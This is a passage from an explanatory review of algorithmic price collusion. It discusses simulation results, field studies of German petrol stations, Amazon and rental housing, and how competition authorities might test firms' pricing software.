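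At a discount factor of 0.96, the most common outcome was a single fixed price, whatever the demand. Sellers in those runs earned 81 percent of the monopoly profit, close to the 85 percent under constant demand. The smallest possible price cut paid off in only 17 percent of cases when demand was low and 31 percent when it was high, which is better evidence of collusion than the profits are. But the fixed price depended partly on how Ye programmed the sellers' memory. When they also remembered last period's demand, 57 percent of runs had higher prices in booms.

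Patient sellers who observe demand shocks can still collude, but the shocks can completely change the pattern of collusion. The three-market comparison could not show this because its sellers did not observe the shocks.

Real sellers' costs also change. Ballestero's experiment with fluctuating costs suggests that the high prices in Klein's market do not depend on constant costs, but changing costs make prices harder to interpret. In the standard logit market, two sellers that charge 1.70 have a price gain of 0.50. If both sellers' unit costs rise by 0.10 and they keep their prices the same, the price gain falls to 0.35. An analyst who kept using the old benchmarks would overstate the price gain after a cost increase and understate it after a decrease.

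### Different algorithms, or none

In most simulations, both sellers use the same software, but a real firm may compete with a different program or with a manager who sets prices by hand. Werner (2025) compared self-learning pricing algorithms with human sellers in the same experimental market. With two firms, replacing people with algorithms left prices unchanged or raised them. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

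For a market with two sellers, a simulation in which both use a pricing algorithm probably gives the upper end of the price effect. It would overstate the effect if only one firm had adopted the software.

Two algorithms of the same type may behave differently if they trained separately than if they trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learning sellers that had stopped learning with new partners, the sellers lost most of their price gain. Friedrich and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms compete at first when they meet a new opponent and return to high prices only after further learning. They suggest that firms could shorten this period of competition by agreeing on similar training methods, and they think such an agreement would probably be legal.

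### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which of them adopted it. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption dates from detailed price data by looking for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals.

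Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their margins. To address this, the study used adoption decisions across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. This method can isolate the software's effect if the brand's decisions affect the station's margins only through the station's own adoption.

Margins rose after adoption only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both adopted. Papers that cite the study differ on the size of the increase. Koirala and Laine report almost 28 percent for duopolies, the figure in a 2020 working paper, while Friedrich and colleagues report 38 percent, citing the 2024 article.

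The comparison with local monopolies is the most informative part of the design. If the software raised margins only by estimating demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. They did not, so the software probably affected competition.

#### Why the margins do not identify a demand model

The same percentage increase in margins can imply very different price gains in different demand models. The next table shows how much full collusion could raise the margin in each textbook market and what price gain the two reported margin increases would imply. It assumes that stations charged the Nash price before adoption.

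| Market | Largest increase up to the monopoly price | Price gain if margins rise 28% | Price gain if margins rise 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logit | 96% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Hotelling, valuation 1.75 | 25% | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| Hotelling, valuation 2 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Linear, d = 0.25 | 17% | 1.68 | 2.28 |
| Linear, d = 0.5 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The usual Hotelling and linear calibrations can produce either increase only with prices above the monopoly level. A small change in valuation or substitutability removes this problem, so the evidence counts against those calibrations but not against the demand formulas. The last two columns are identical for a Hotelling market with a valuation of 2 and a linear market with d = 0.5. To tell the two markets apart, a researcher would need to know how many drivers switch stations and how many buy less petrol when prices rise. The study's margins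 are measured over wholesale prices, so they don't account for a station's other costs.

#### Why the margins do not reveal the algorithm

Klein's simulated sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts, while those of Hansen and colleagues do so because they make the same mistake as each other. Either explanation fits a rise in margins that occurs only when both stations adopt pricing software. Assad, Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that even a causal link between adoption and higher margins does not show which strategies raised the margins. They also mention that at least one company advertised its software to several stations and brands in Germany. If competitors use the same supplier, its software might coordinate their prices without either station's program learning to collude.

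The study supports the general concern that algorithms can weaken competition, but it does not show that German petrol stations use Q-learning or that their software punishes price cuts.

### Evidence from Amazon and rental housing

Zhao and Berman looked for their advertising effect in data collected from Amazon between April 2024 and April 2025. They searched for 2,382 popular keywords every three hours and recorded the prices and positions of more than two million products. They used changes in rankings and estimated sales to infer how far down the page buyers usually looked.

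Zhao and Berman could not observe which sellers used algorithms, so they counted a product as algorithmically priced if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the average price in its market. On average, 31 percent of sellers met this standard. More algorithm use was associated with higher prices where buyers searched widely and, as the simulation predicted, with lower prices where buyers stopped early. The pattern remained when they controlled for product category.

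This is encouraging for the theory but far from a direct test. Prices can move together because wholesale costs change, even when people set them by hand. Zhao and Berman describe their analysis as correlational. The data also cannot show whether any seller learned to bid less because its rival did.

A 2023 study of US rental housing by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that pricing algorithms made rents more responsive to market conditions and led to higher rents and lower occupancy. A covered Hotelling market could not reproduce the lower occupancy, because everyone in it buys. Logit and linear demand both allow it, so the fall in occupancy alone does not show which of those two fits the market better.

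### Testing a firm's software in a copy of its market

Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities test suspect software in a simulation, which would address a gap in the field evidence. Price records show how sellers responded to the price cuts that took place, but not how they would have responded to others. An authority with access to the software could force a cut, watch the response and repeat the test under different conditions. It could then distinguish a program that punishes rivals for cutting prices from one that has not learned that a price cut would be profitable.

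The test would have to reproduce more than the firm's program. Each part of the copy could change the result.

#### Estimated demand

The authority would first have to estimate how buyers respond to prices. Sales records help, but they omit people who looked at a product and bought nothing. The estimated quality of the outside good therefore depends on an assumption about how many potential buyers there were.

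In the standard logit market, a price of 1.55 gives a price gain of 0.17. If the outside good has a quality of 0.5 instead of 0, the same price gives a price gain of 0.77. An authority that misjudges how attractive it is to buy nothing could therefore mistake a mild price increase for near-monopoly pricing. With nested or mixed logit, the authority would have even more parameters to estimate.

The copy would also need to include any feature that changes the competitive price, such as limited seats, a second group of users or an advertising auction. If a copy of Zhao and Berman's market left out the auction, someone using it could conclude that the software had caused harm when it had lowered prices.

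#### Actual rivals

A competition authority might have one firm's software but not its competitors'. The easiest substitute would be a second copy of the same program, but this could create coordination that does not exist in the real market. Den Boer and colleagues criticise the same symmetry in the original simulations. Using simple programs as the rivals could instead hide real coordination, if the tested software keeps prices high only with programs it recognises.

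The authority would therefore need the rivals' programs or, if it can't get them, a range of plausible substitutes. It should also force price cuts on each seller in turn, to avoid the error in den Boer and colleagues' counterexample.

#### The firm's own training

Software that has learned from years of sales may behave differently from a fresh copy. The authority would need the saved program, the firm's training data and the rules for how the program keeps learning. Retraining it from scratch could give a different answer, since the training procedure alone can change the profit gain considerably. For a language model, the authority would also need the exact version, the prompt and the price history it receives.

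#### How much weight a test can carry

Den Boer and colleagues doubt that a firm can learn its customers' preferences in a simulation, and this doubt applies equally to a competition authority. They are also reluctant to treat self-learning software as suspect in general, which is a good reason not to test every pricing program and treat a high score as proof of collusion.

This objection to testing software is weaker when investigators already have a reason to look, such as internal documents or a sudden rise in margins after several firms adopt the same product. The most useful result would then be that the firm's program punishes price cuts across many plausible demand estimates and rivals. The size of the overcharge would be much less reliable because it depends directly on the estimated benchmarks.

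Even clear evidence of punishment might not establish an offence. Assad, Calvano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that competition law did not prohibit algorithms from learning to collude without communication between firms.

Authorities can also use simulations to compare market rules without having to accuse a particular firm. The same review describes work by Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest on platforms that show products more prominently when their sellers cut prices. In their simulations, such rules could reduce algorithmic collusion and sometimes raised the platform's profit. Errors in the demand estimate that would make a calculated overcharge useless may not change how several rules rank, though researchers would still have to check this.

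#### What authorities have said since 2025

Competition authorities remain concerned about algorithmic pricing. It was a particular focus of the summit of G7 competition authorities and policymakers in Ottawa, which ended in October 2025 (Khan, 2025, *G7 summit discusses competition issues related to algorithmic pricing*). *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a background note that Canada requested from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) while it held the G7 presidency, reviews legislation and enforcement in the G7 countries. It acknowledges that pricing algorithms can make markets more efficient, but concentrates on the risks to competition, consumer protection and privacy.

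In a background note for a global competition forum in December 2025, the OECD Secretariat raised concerns including algorithmic collusion, personalised pricing and firms' dependence on a small number of AI model providers, according to Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition effects of AI adoption in downstream markets*. That dependence matters for test design because competing sellers that use the same provider's model may be more alike than sellers that each built their own software.
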